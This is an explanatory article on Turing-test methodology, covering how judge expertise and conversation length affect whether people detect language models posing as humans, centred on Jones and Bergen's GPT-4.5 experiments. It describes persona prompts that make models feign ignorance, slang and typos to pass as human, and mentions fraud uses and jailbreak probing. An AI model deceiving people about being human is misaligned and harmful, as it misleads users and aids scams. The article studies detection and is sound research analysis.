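# How judge expertise and conversation length affect the detection of language models posing as people

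## What an imitation test measures and who serves as judge

In an imitation test, better known as a Turing test, a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether a hidden partner, called the witness, is a human or a machine. In a live conversation, the judge is also called the interrogator. In recent tests the machine is usually a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Experimenters often give the model a persona prompt, written instructions that describe a character and a typing style to imitate. Most judges have been lay judges, meaning crowdworkers or students whom the experimenters recruited without regard to their knowledge of AI or language.

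Any score from such a test therefore applies only to a particular machine with particular instructions, assessed by particular judges in a certain amount of time. The score might be different with other judges or more time.

### Turing's game and the two formats

The British mathematician Alan Turing described a contest of this kind three times. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, a rather poor chess player exchanges moves with someone in another room and tries to tell whether the opponent is another poor player or an operator working through a chess program on paper. Turing had tried a similar setup and thought the player might find it quite hard to tell.

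Turing (1950) described the famous version of the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with a man, a woman and an interrogator who knows them only as X and Y and questions both in writing. The man tries to make the interrogator misidentify them, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

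The three-party test descends from that game: the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and decides which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and answers "human" or "machine". In the 1950 paper, Turing compared this form to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He described it more fully in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In that version, a jury questions the witness, and each juror judges many times and sometimes faces a real man, so jurors cannot simply answer "machine" every time. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) treats the second witness of 1950 and the repeated trials of 1952 as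 two ways of giving the judge a real choice.

The interrogator in these games is on guard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* points out that a program has not passed if it fools only people who suspect nothing. The human witness is supposed to help the interrogator, but some later versions dropped that rule. In the online game *Human or Not?*, both players judged each other, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) note in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that players could pretend to be chatbots to mislead their partner. Mistaking such a player for a machine is hardly a sign of poor judgement.

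### Counting the verdicts

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, and the pass rate is the share of games in which the interrogator takes the machine for a human. In a three-party test the two add up to 100%, because an interrogator who chooses the wrong witness has passed the machine. If interrogators pick the human in 15 games out of 20, their accuracy is 75% and the machine's pass rate is 25%. Interrogators who guess at random will be right about half the time. A perfect imitation would also lead to 50% accuracy, since interrogators couldn't tell the two witnesses apart.

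Two-party tests require more detailed scoring because an interrogator can favour one answer. For example, two hypothetical groups of interrogators, one trusting and one wary, each play 40 games, 20 with human witnesses and 20 with the same machine.

| Interrogators | Witness | Verdict "human" | Verdict "machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Human (20 games) | 14 | 6 |
| Trusting | Machine (20 games) | 10 | 10 |
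| Wary | Human (20 games) | 10 | 10 |
| Wary | Machine (20 games) | 6 | 14 |

With the trusting group, the machine passes in 10 of 20 games (50%), and real humans pass in 14 of 20 (70%). The interrogator wrongly calls the other six humans machines, which gives a false positive rate of 30%. The interrogator correctly identifies the human in 14 games and the machine in 10, so accuracy is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

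The wary group also gets 24 verdicts right, an accuracy of 60%, but the machine's pass rate is only 30% and the false positive rate is 50%. The machine is the same and both groups are equally accurate, so the pass rate is 20 points lower only because the wary group says "machine" more readily.

When human and machine games are equal in number, a simple formula connects the figures:

accuracy = 50% + (human pass rate − machine pass rate) / 2

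For the trusting group, accuracy is 50% plus half of 20 points, or 60%. A two-party pass rate of 50% means little by itself, because accuracy depends on the gap between the pass rates of the machine and of real humans with the same judges. Interrogators who cannot tell the witnesses apart, but who answer "human" 70% of the time out of politeness, will pass 70% of the machines and 70% of the people. Accuracy can also mislead if there are unequal numbers of machine and human games. With three machine games for every human one, an interrogator who always answers "machine" scores 75% without being able to tell them apart.

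Researchers have not agreed on what pass rate a machine must reach. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) sets it at 50% when there are two witnesses. For a single witness, it first requires that no judge identify the machine, a standard real people would also fail, and then allows that fooling 90% of judges might be enough. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) compares a two-party pass rate with 50% and adds a control. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, must score below chance, or the test is too insensitive to count. This control guards well against careless judging, but it does not deal with the trusting group above, whose machine scores exactly 50% and is still less convincing than a person. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) compares a machine's pass rate with both chance and the human rate, which is safer.

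False positives were common long before language models. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in *The Essential Turing* (2004), describes the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. Judges there mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. In ten interviews with Parry, an early program by Kenneth Colby, the judges made five errors, and four of them were humans taken for a computer. Copeland presumes that jurors were determined not to be fooled. He prefers the three-party form for that reason: an interrogator who must pick one human cannot call everybody a machine. Better machines should make the problem worse, since an interrogator who thinks highly of AI has more reason to doubt a real person. (The term itself can trip a reader up. Shieber uses "false positive" for the opposite error, a machine that slips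 through.)

### Accuracy below 50%

A judge with no information about the witnesses can do worse than chance only by bad luck. If the experimenter places the machine on the left or right at random, any habit unconnected with the witnesses, such as always choosing the left one, is right half the time in the long run. In 100 three-party games, pure guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct answers about 96% of the time.

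When accuracy falls to 30% over many games, the judges are noticing a real difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would score 70%. Suppose that six in ten interrogators treat slang as a sign of a human and the rest guess. Suppose also that the machine, because of its persona prompt, uses more slang than the human in nine games out of ten. The interrogators who rely on slang are right in one game out of ten, which adds 6 points to overall accuracy. Those who guess are right half the time, which adds 20. Overall accuracy is therefore 26%, even though most of the interrogators noticed a real difference.

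*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never score above 50% on the test, because the best it can do is be indistinguishable from a human. A higher score, such as the 73% pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, means that the machine fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the humans did. In a two-party test, the equivalent result is a higher pass rate for the machine than for the humans.

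A misled judge, who relies on a cue that points the wrong way, can return to 50% accuracy by ignoring that cue, but an uninformed judge can only improve by finding a cue that works. An average of 50% does not prove that everyone was guessing. The average would be the same if half the judges were right 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so a group that averages 50% may still include some very good detectors.

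### What Turing said about time and judges

The five-minute limit comes from a forecast Turing made in 1950. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of being right "after five minutes of questioning". He was writing about the three-party game, so the forecast amounts to a pass rate of at least 30%. Some later writers turned that 30% into a pass mark. Copeland found others who reversed the figures and credited Turing with predicting that machines would fool the interrogator 70% of the time.

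The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable parts of the test, which Turing fixed only in his prediction. Temtsin and colleagues go further and observe that he never set a duration at all. They and Copeland take the benchmark to be how often interrogators err when a man imitates a woman. Shieber's benchmark is instead a judge who does no better than chance. Turing's question, whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often", fits the man-and-woman benchmark better, though most modern experimenters have used 50%.

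By 1952 Turing sounded more cautious. Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." In the script that Copeland printed, Turing says the machine has to fool a large share of the jurors, who "should not be expert about machines". He named no time limit for the jury.

Turing gave no reason for the restriction, but a likely one appears in his 1948 report. He wrote there that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who has found out the rules behind a machine's behaviour is no longer tempted to call it intelligent. The restriction was probably deliberate. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the speakers read from prepared scripts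 and that Turing had revised his part more than anyone. It is slightly uncertain whether he said it on air as written, because according to a note on the script, the BBC's Talks Department had not checked it against the broadcast.

Copeland uses the restriction on expert judges to answer what he calls "fiendish expert" objections, in which a specialist unmasks the machine with a clever trick. Robert French had proposed one such trick. People recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread", so an interrogator could compare the witnesses' reaction times with those of ordinary people. Copeland replies that Turing was willing to exclude expert jurors, and that in any case the interrogator may only ask questions, not use timing equipment. Copeland would also exclude experts on the mind, which goes beyond what Turing said.

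Some imitation tests have excluded experts, and others have used them. Temtsin and colleagues kept people from their university's computer science and philosophy departments out of the human-and-machine games. The Loebner Prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), used a panel of expert judges. The right choice depends on the test's purpose. Turing wanted a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and a juror who already knows how the machine works may be poorly suited to that. If the purpose is to learn whether people can detect a machine, it would be odd to leave out those most likely to succeed.

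### Three kinds of expertise

In 1952, an expert on machines was someone who knew how computers worked. Expertise in language models comes in at least three kinds, and a person may have any one of them without the others.

Frequent users of language models, especially those who write with them, read a lot of model output and may come to recognise its common phrases or a typical way of building a paragraph. They can do this without knowing anything about how a model works.

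Linguists, editors and writing teachers can describe a dialect or a shift of tone more exactly than most people. This helps them as judges only if machine text differs from human text in ways they have learnt to notice, and a linguist who has seen little machine text may not know which differences to look for.

AI researchers know how developers train models, what instructions models can receive, and where they tend to fail. This knowledge could help them ask good questions in a live conversation. It may help less with a finished essay, and some researchers work mostly on code and measurements and read little model prose.

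An experiment that compares "experts" with "non-experts" has to specify which kind of expertise it recruited for. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes live games with an exit survey that asked participants separately about their knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots. Both answers can be useful, but they are self-reported and don't measure skill with language.

### Reading a text and questioning a partner

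Judges' tasks also differ. Some judges read a finished text, such as an article, an essay or a transcript of someone else's chat, while others question a witness who answers them.

A transcript judge reads a completed conversation and cannot ask questions. The judge can reread sentences, compare the opening with the end, and look for habits that only show over several hundred words, but depends wholly on the interrogator for evidence. If the interrogator never asked the witness a hard question, the judge will never learn how the witness would have answered it. *Inverse Turing Bench* deliberately puts automated judges in this position by giving them 557 pairs of completed dialogues from five-minute three-party games.

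The interrogator in the original games could choose what to ask next. Turing illustrated this advantage with an oral examination, where a follow-up question shows whether the student can defend a line of a sonnet as well as recite it. But the interrogator has limited time to think of questions, type them and follow the answers, and in a three-party test must divide that time between two witnesses. The interrogator may get only a handful of short messages, with far less prose to examine than a single page of an essay.

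Skill at spotting machine-written articles therefore need not carry over to spotting a model in conversation, or the reverse. A frequent user of language models who easily identifies such articles may not recognise a model from a few one-line replies, particularly if a persona prompt has changed its usual style. Someone who is good at exposing a model by questioning it can't use that skill on a finished article.

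## The view that the five-minute results are sound

GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate comes from experiments that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) conclude from this figure that lay judges who chat for five minutes with a real person and a suitably instructed model can't reliably tell which is which. The article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, after a preprint in March 2025.

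Their argument goes like this:

1. Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they were not all guessing.
2. The same interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the human more often than chance can explain.
3. Interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models, or who often used chatbots, were not consistently more accurate. The result therefore does not seem to depend on ignorant judges.

The data support the claims about ELIZA and GPT-4.5 well. The claim about knowledge is the most relevant to who should judge, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

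### The two-party tests that came first

Jones and Bergen had already tested GPT-4 in the two-party format in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 402 interrogators through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had one five-minute chat with GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and actual people in 67%. With equal numbers of GPT-4 and human games, those rates give an accuracy of 56.5%, so despite the title, interrogators could tell GPT-4 from a person slightly better than by guessing.

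The 2025 version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* adds a group of undergraduates. They judged the newer GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 47%.

The philosopher Marco Giunti proposes a rule for both two-party and three-party tests in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* (2025). A machine passes if interrogators take it for a human at least as often as they recognise the real human. In a three-party test, this means the machine must be taken for the human at least 50% of the time. In a two-party test, it must match the human pass rate, which GPT-4 missed by 13 percentage points and GPT-4o exceeded by 6. Giunti also measures how close a machine comes by dividing its pass rate by the rate it has to match, which gives GPT-4 a score of 0.81. A machine that only just fulfilled Turing's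 30% forecast would score 0.6.

Jones and Bergen expected the three-party format to be harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### How the three-party experiments worked

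Jones and Bergen first ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who had an average age of 21 and took part for course credit. They then repeated it with 158 Prolific workers, who had an average age of 39 and received a flat payment. Neither group earned anything extra for correct verdicts.

Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one with a machine and the other with a person from the same group. The interrogator wrote first in each window, and the two sides then took turns sending messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators chose the witness they believed was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They received no feedback between rounds.

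Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median length was 8 messages over 4.2 minutes, so a typical interrogator judged each witness on about four replies.

The main machines were GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, a model from Meta. Jones and Bergen tested each with two prompts. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also supplied the rules, recent news and a few facts that the participants would know, such as the Prolific payment or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven language models. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away.

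The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which had only the short prompt. Each interrogator questioned GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMA with the persona, one of those two models without the persona, and one baseline. Nobody questioned the same kind of witness twice, so the 254 verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona came from about 254 people, and a few gullible judges could not have produced its score.

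### Pass rates in the two groups

| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 games |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% of 108 games | 65% of 139 games |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 26% of 53 games | 47% of 70 games |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% of 65 games | 42% of 76 games |
| ELIZA | None | 18% of 60 games | 27% of 73 games |
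| GPT-4o | No | 17% of 54 games | 25% of 71 games |

Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They predicted that interrogators would do no better than chance against the two models with personas, and they also tested the stronger hypothesis that these models would beat the humans. GPT-4.5 did so in both groups, by margins that guessing would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. LLaMA beat the humans among Prolific workers, but its 45% win rate among undergraduates did not differ significantly from 50%.

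The weaker hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because a machine passes as long as its score is not significantly below 50%. The fewer the games, the further a score can fall below 50% before the difference is significant. With 76 games, any score above about 41% passes. GPT-4.5 without its persona therefore counted as indistinguishable from a human among Prolific workers, although they picked the right witness in 44 games and the wrong one in 32. LLaMA's result with the undergraduates has a similar weakness. Its score of 45% in 108 games is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so it could be as good as a person or clearly worse.

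GPT-4.5 with its persona passes without this leniency. Giunti writes that its scores, if confirmed, are the first experimental demonstration of a machine passing under his absolute rule. The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

### Were the interrogators trying?

Participants on a flat fee have little reason to work hard, and a group that answered at random would give every machine a pass rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen again included ELIZA to check for random answers. The interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 102 of 133 games, or 77%.

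That rules out guessing by every interrogator, though some may still have guessed. If attentive interrogators always catch ELIZA and inattentive ones guess at random, ELIZA passes in half of the guesses, so a pass rate of 23% means that up to 46% of the verdicts were guesses. The real share was probably lower, because some people who judged ELIZA to be human gave a reason. One thought an AI would not be so rude. They expected a polite modern chatbot, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, didn't resemble one.

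Even if 46% of verdicts were random guesses, they would not explain GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate, because guessing pulls a pass rate towards 50%. The guesses would contribute 23 of the 73 percentage points. The other 50 would have to come from the remaining 54% of verdicts, so attentive interrogators must have chosen the machine more than nine times out of ten. If more of the verdicts were guesses, attentive interrogators must have chosen it even more often.

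Carelessness seems to hide little of the judges' skill at detecting LLaMA, though it could in principle hide some because LLaMA's score is close to 50%. Among undergraduates, ELIZA's score of 18% means that up to 37% of verdicts could have been random guesses. Removing that many would raise the students' accuracy against LLaMA from 55% to about 57%.

The GPT-4o games are better evidence than the ELIZA games that interrogators could spot a modern chatbot, because ELIZA dates from 1966. GPT-4o writes fluently, and it was told that it was in a Turing test and given the same background information as the other models. Interrogators still picked the human over it in 98 of 125 games. They evidently had workable ideas about how a chatbot writes when nobody has given it a character to play.

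### How much depends on the persona prompt

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's pass rate rose from 28% to 69% among undergraduates and from 42% to 76% among Prolific workers. LLaMA's rose by 19 percentage points in one group and 18 in the other. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The interrogators' stated reasons suggest why a character matters so much. Jones and Bergen classified 27% of the reasons as concerning a witness's language, such as a typing error, and 23% as concerning how the conversation flowed. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. A prompt that changes how a model types will affect much of what these interrogators looked at.

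Writing such a prompt takes some trial and error. In an interview for Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones described how hard it was to stop the model from behaving like ChatGPT. It had to use sentence fragments, as people do when texting. Spelling mistakes were harder to get right, because a model strongly instructed to make them will put one in every word, and they don't resemble human typos.

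Jones and Bergen had seen the same sensitivity in the public online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. GPT-4's pass rate there ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, although the 6% is based on only 18 games. The most successful prompt was a light edit of one that had scored 39%, changed mainly to make the character less informal. Similar edits to other prompts did not help. Jones and Bergen often found it hard to say why a prompt worked.

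The person who wrote the prompt could be given the credit for passing, but Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. With no prompt at all, a language model would fail for a trivial reason, such as saying that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same manner into a model so that it needed no persona prompt, and Jones and Bergen doubt that this would change the conclusion much. They concede that the gap between results with and without the persona prompt matters, because without it the model had still been told the purpose of the game and could not work out how to seem human. Bergen made the same point in UC San Diego's announcement of the results, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human but are less able to "figure out what it would take".

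The objection has some force if the test is supposed to measure the machine's intelligence, but much less if the question is whether people can detect a machine set up to deceive them. A fraudster can also write a persona prompt, and can try several before choosing one.

Another problem is that the machines were coached, while the human witnesses got no advice on what sort of person interrogators find convincing. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The 73% figure therefore comes from comparing a machine in a well-chosen role with people who were given no role.

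According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can seem more human than a human because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might also win most of the time because of their personality or way of writing.

That explanation is plausible, but it fits badly with the word "indistinguishable", which Jones and Bergen use for a machine that reaches 50% in a three-party test. A score of 73% means that interrogators noticed a real difference between the witnesses and misread it. The experiment shows that lay judges did not know the shy, slangy witness was likely to be the machine, but it does not show that the witnesses were impossible to tell apart.

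### Whether knowledge of language models helped

In an exit survey after the last round, participants gave their age, gender and education, and reported how familiar they were with the workings of language models and how often they used chatbots. They also said how intelligent they thought AI was and how accurate they thought their own verdicts had been. Jones and Bergen then checked which answers were associated with higher accuracy.

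Neither familiarity with language models nor frequency of chatbot use had a significant effect on accuracy in either group. A few other factors did, but each in only one group. Undergraduates who thought they had done well were more accurate. Among the Prolific workers, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games completed and how intelligent they believed AI to be. Jones and Bergen conclude that the ability to detect a machine is "relatively homogeneous among the population".

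This may be only weak evidence about experts. The analysis was exploratory, meaning that Jones and Bergen looked for patterns in the survey instead of testing a prediction on a sample recruited for the purpose. The survey also relied on self-reports and had no test of expertise, so a person who has read a few articles and a person who trains models could both call themselves very familiar with the technology.

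More importantly, neither group is likely to have contained many experts. Suppose that five of the 158 Prolific workers were experts who were right 80% of the time, while everyone else was right 47% of the time. The five would supply about 3% of the verdicts and raise the group's accuracy by one percentage point. Any enthusiastic amateurs would also give the same survey answer as the experts, so comparing judges by their answers could easily hide the experts' higher accuracy.

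Each person also gave at most four verdicts, and some machines were much harder to detect than others. Someone who is right 80% of the time will get two or fewer of four verdicts right about 18% of the time, and someone who guesses will get three or more right 31% of the time. Four verdicts are therefore too few to tell whether a person is a good detector, although averages over many people can still reveal a large effect.

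Experience might also make judges better at detecting one model but worse at detecting another. A frequent chatbot user may quickly recognise GPT-4o's ordinary style, then mistake GPT-4.5 for a person because it avoids that style. If the two effects cancelled out, experienced judges would be no more accurate overall, even though experience had changed their verdicts.

The earlier two-party studies differ on whether knowing about language models makes judges more accurate. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate. Most of the difference was between those with no knowledge and those with at least some. The players, unpaid volunteers who had come through social media, were also more accurate the more games they had played. The effect of knowledge looks fragile, however, because none of the survey variables was significant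 when Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis with d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell witnesses apart from a general leaning towards one answer.

For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen preregistered the prediction that interrogators who knew more about language models would be more accurate. Interrogators rated their own familiarity with language models from 1 to 4, and the ratings had no detectable relation to accuracy. This is better evidence than the later exit surveys, because Jones and Bergen had predicted the opposite. But each of the 402 interrogators gave only one verdict. If half of them had been knowledgeable and ten percentage points more accurate than the rest, the study would have had roughly an even chance of missing the difference.

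These results make it unlikely that ordinary differences in familiarity with AI have a large effect on how well lay judges do. They can't show whether a linguist, an AI researcher or someone who reads machine text all day would do better, because Jones and Bergen did not recruit such people as a group.

The judges were also less alike than the word "homogeneous" suggests. Across all the machines, the undergraduates were right in 272 of 447 games (61%) and the Prolific workers in 272 of 576 (47%). The two groups met the different machines in similar proportions, and a 14-point gap is far too large to be chance. The students may have benefited from having things in common with the human witnesses, who were fellow students. Accuracy clearly depended on who was judging, even though no single survey answer predicted it in both groups.

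### What Jones and Bergen leave open

Jones and Bergen call their test "standard" because it has the features most writers associate with Turing's game: three parties, five minutes, a lay interrogator and a lay human witness. They acknowledge that Turing did not say whether the participants should be experts, how much they should know about one another or what they should stand to gain.

Giunti defends the five-minute limit in reply to another critic, Restrepo Echavarría, who claimed that no test shorter than five minutes is serious. Giunti argues that interrogators should in theory talk for as long as they like, but that an experiment needs a limit. He reads Turing's five minutes as a maximum and points out that most later experimenters have kept to it. This is a good defence of five minutes as a convention, but it doesn't show that five minutes is long enough for a judge to find the differences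 between a model and a person.

Jones and Bergen treat the effect of conversation length as a question for experiment. In their five-minute games, where interrogators could stop early, accuracy against LLaMA was higher in longer conversations, but there was no significant relationship across all machines. They take the LLaMA result as a hint that extra time may help interrogators. This is weak evidence, because interrogators who stop early may differ in other ways from those who use the full time. LLaMA passed again in a 15-minute replication, as did GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, but Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or several hours might be more demanding.

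They are equally open about the judges, and suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. They want to know whether rewarding correct verdicts improves accuracy, and whether people learn from practice with feedback. They also suggest teaching interrogators the kinds of questions that were associated with correct verdicts in their data, to see whether those questions help.

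Jones told UC San Diego that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. Interrogators in the experiments knew that one witness was a machine, and their only task was to find it, whereas most people in an ordinary chat are not looking for a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore suggested in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that their results probably set a lower bound on how often a model could deceive people in everyday life. This is convincing for a brief exchange with a stranger, but less so for an online romance or a business deal, where the other person may have weeks to become suspicious and a lot of money to lose.

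## The view that short tests with lay judges are too easy

Critics of the five-minute results mostly accept the numbers but argue that better judges with more time might have detected the same models. The interrogators saw about four replies from each witness, had no special knowledge of how language models fail, and gained nothing by being right.

Critics want different changes. Temtsin and colleagues object mainly to the time limit and, like Turing, prefer judges who are not experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who have a bet on when a machine will pass, agreed on two-hour interviews but made no rule about what the judges should know. Some forecasters want both long conversations and expert judges, while *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also calls for judges with a reason to try hard.

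### Five minutes for two conversations

In a three-party test, the interrogator must divide the five minutes between two witnesses. Temtsin and colleagues argue that this gives the machine fewer chances to show its abilities, and that time pressure may lead people to ask simpler questions. A chatbot can also "steal time" under any fixed time limit by writing long replies, although the 300-character limit in the UC San Diego games would have made that difficult.

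The number of questions could greatly affect accuracy. Suppose each question has a 2% chance of exposing the machine, and an interrogator who hasn't exposed it guesses. After four questions, the chance of having exposed the machine is 8%, and accuracy is only 54%. At the same pace, two hours would allow roughly 100 questions, which would raise the chance to 87% and accuracy to 93%.

Five minutes was still long enough to detect some machines, since interrogators picked the human over GPT-4o in 78% of games. Dividing the time between a person and a machine also lets the interrogator compare the two. Jones and Bergen add that two models passed even with triple the time limit.

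The arithmetic also assumes that every question has some chance of exposing the model. An interrogator who asks only about hobbies and the weather may be no more likely to detect it after a hundred questions than after four.

### Judges who don't know what to ask

Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of their games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Questions about the weather or about being human were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about love or the feeling of wind on one's face because their training text is full of them.

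Interrogators were most often right when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make the model ignore its instructions. They seldom did either. Someone who knew the weaknesses of language models might have tried them more often, or might have exploited a model's poor counting by asking how many words a sentence contains. If such knowledge raised the chance of exposing the machine from 2% to 20% per question, accuracy would reach 80% after only four questions. But it's unclear how much the unusual questions helped, because the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

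One reply is that Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. This is a good answer to the claim that lay judges make the test illegitimate, but it doesn't show whether experts would catch the machine.

Judges can also have the wrong kind of expertise. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes an experiment with Colby's program Parry, which imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with Parry and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Their expertise was in patients rather than programs, and real patients with paranoia also give evasive or irrelevant answers. The critics' argument therefore holds only for judges who know how machines differ from people.

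### Judges with little reason to try

The 2025 preprint of the UC San Diego study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reports that Prolific workers received a flat $13.75 for a task of about 50 minutes. A game ended as soon as the interrogator gave a verdict, so interrogators could save time by guessing quickly without losing pay. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also objects that no quiz checked whether participants had understood the rules, and that everyone switched between questioning and answering.

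At least half of the games lasted more than four of the allowed five minutes, so most interrogators don't seem to have rushed. Random guessing also can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. Low effort could still have affected the results if interrogators asked easy questions and trusted their first impressions.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports an experiment that compared an easier and a harder test, with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website as judges. In the easier test, each judge chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always a machine. In the harder test, each judge had five minutes with a human and a machine side by side, took a short quiz on the rules beforehand, and earned a bonus for a correct verdict. When the machine had a persona prompt, the judges' accuracy rose from 44% in the easier test (18 of 41 judges) to 71% in the harder one (22 of 31). Without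 the prompt, it rose from 68% to 93%.

These differences are large, but the experimenters changed several conditions at once, so they can't tell which one helped. The easier test also had no human witnesses, so its accuracy was only the share of judges who answered "machine". Judges inclined to assume they were talking to a person would score badly on it even if they could tell people from machines quite well.

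The machine was Llama 3.2 1B, about 400 times smaller than the LLaMA model that Jones and Bergen tested. Apart from the quiz, the bonus and the separate roles, the harder test closely resembled theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence against two-minute chats with a single partner than against five-minute three-party games.

### Characters that excuse bad answers

In 2014, the organisers of an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues say the organisers mistook Turing's forecast for a pass mark, and that the judges may have been more forgiving because they thought they were talking to a child. The program had been one of four finalists for the Loebner Prize nine years earlier, according to Stern's *It's That Time of Year Again* (2005).

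Shieber had already named this trick "PARRY's finesse". The programmer picks a character for whom bad answers are normal, so the program's failures look like part of the character. Joseph Weintraub used a similar trick in the program that won the first Loebner Prize in 1991. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could mistake a nonsensical reply for a joke.

Temtsin and colleagues see a similar device in the prompt for GPT-4's two-party test, which described someone young and "kind of sassy" who was "pretty bad at math" and happy to admit not knowing things. The 2025 preprint shows that the later persona prompt for GPT-4.5 included the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge". An interrogator learns very little when such a witness can't answer a hard question.

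Unlike Goostman's character, which hid the program's limitations, GPT-4.5's mostly hid its abilities. A language model can often answer questions on every subject, which most people can't, and it gives itself away if it does. In the games that Jones and Bergen analysed, verdicts that mentioned a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Ignorance was a sign of a human, and the persona prompt told the model to imitate it. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

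Jones and Bergen also argue that a model can't win a three-party test with superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. This comparison works well against a character like Goostman, whose poor answers would appear beside a competent adult's. It works less well when the interrogator makes small talk in both windows and never asks anything that a shy 19-year-old should be able to answer.

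The excuse would also be less useful if the human witnesses were experts, because a witness who knew very little would then stand out.

### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize ran from 1991 to 2019, and its organisers varied both the judges and the time allowed for conversations. Hugh Loebner founded it to reward the most human-like program each year, with larger prizes for one that could pass a Turing test.

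The first contest, at Boston's Computer Museum, had ten lay judges. Shieber, a referee, writes that the committee found them through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". The judges were supposed to have about 15 minutes with each witness, but equipment failures delayed the start, and the organisers cut this to about seven minutes so that journalists could meet their deadlines.

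Six programs and two people took part, and each kept to a single topic. The judges mistook a program for a human in eight of 60 verdicts, and five of the ten judges made that mistake with Weintraub's program. According to Shieber, computer experts could easily tell which witnesses were programs, because the programs repeated the judges' own words and reacted to obvious keywords.

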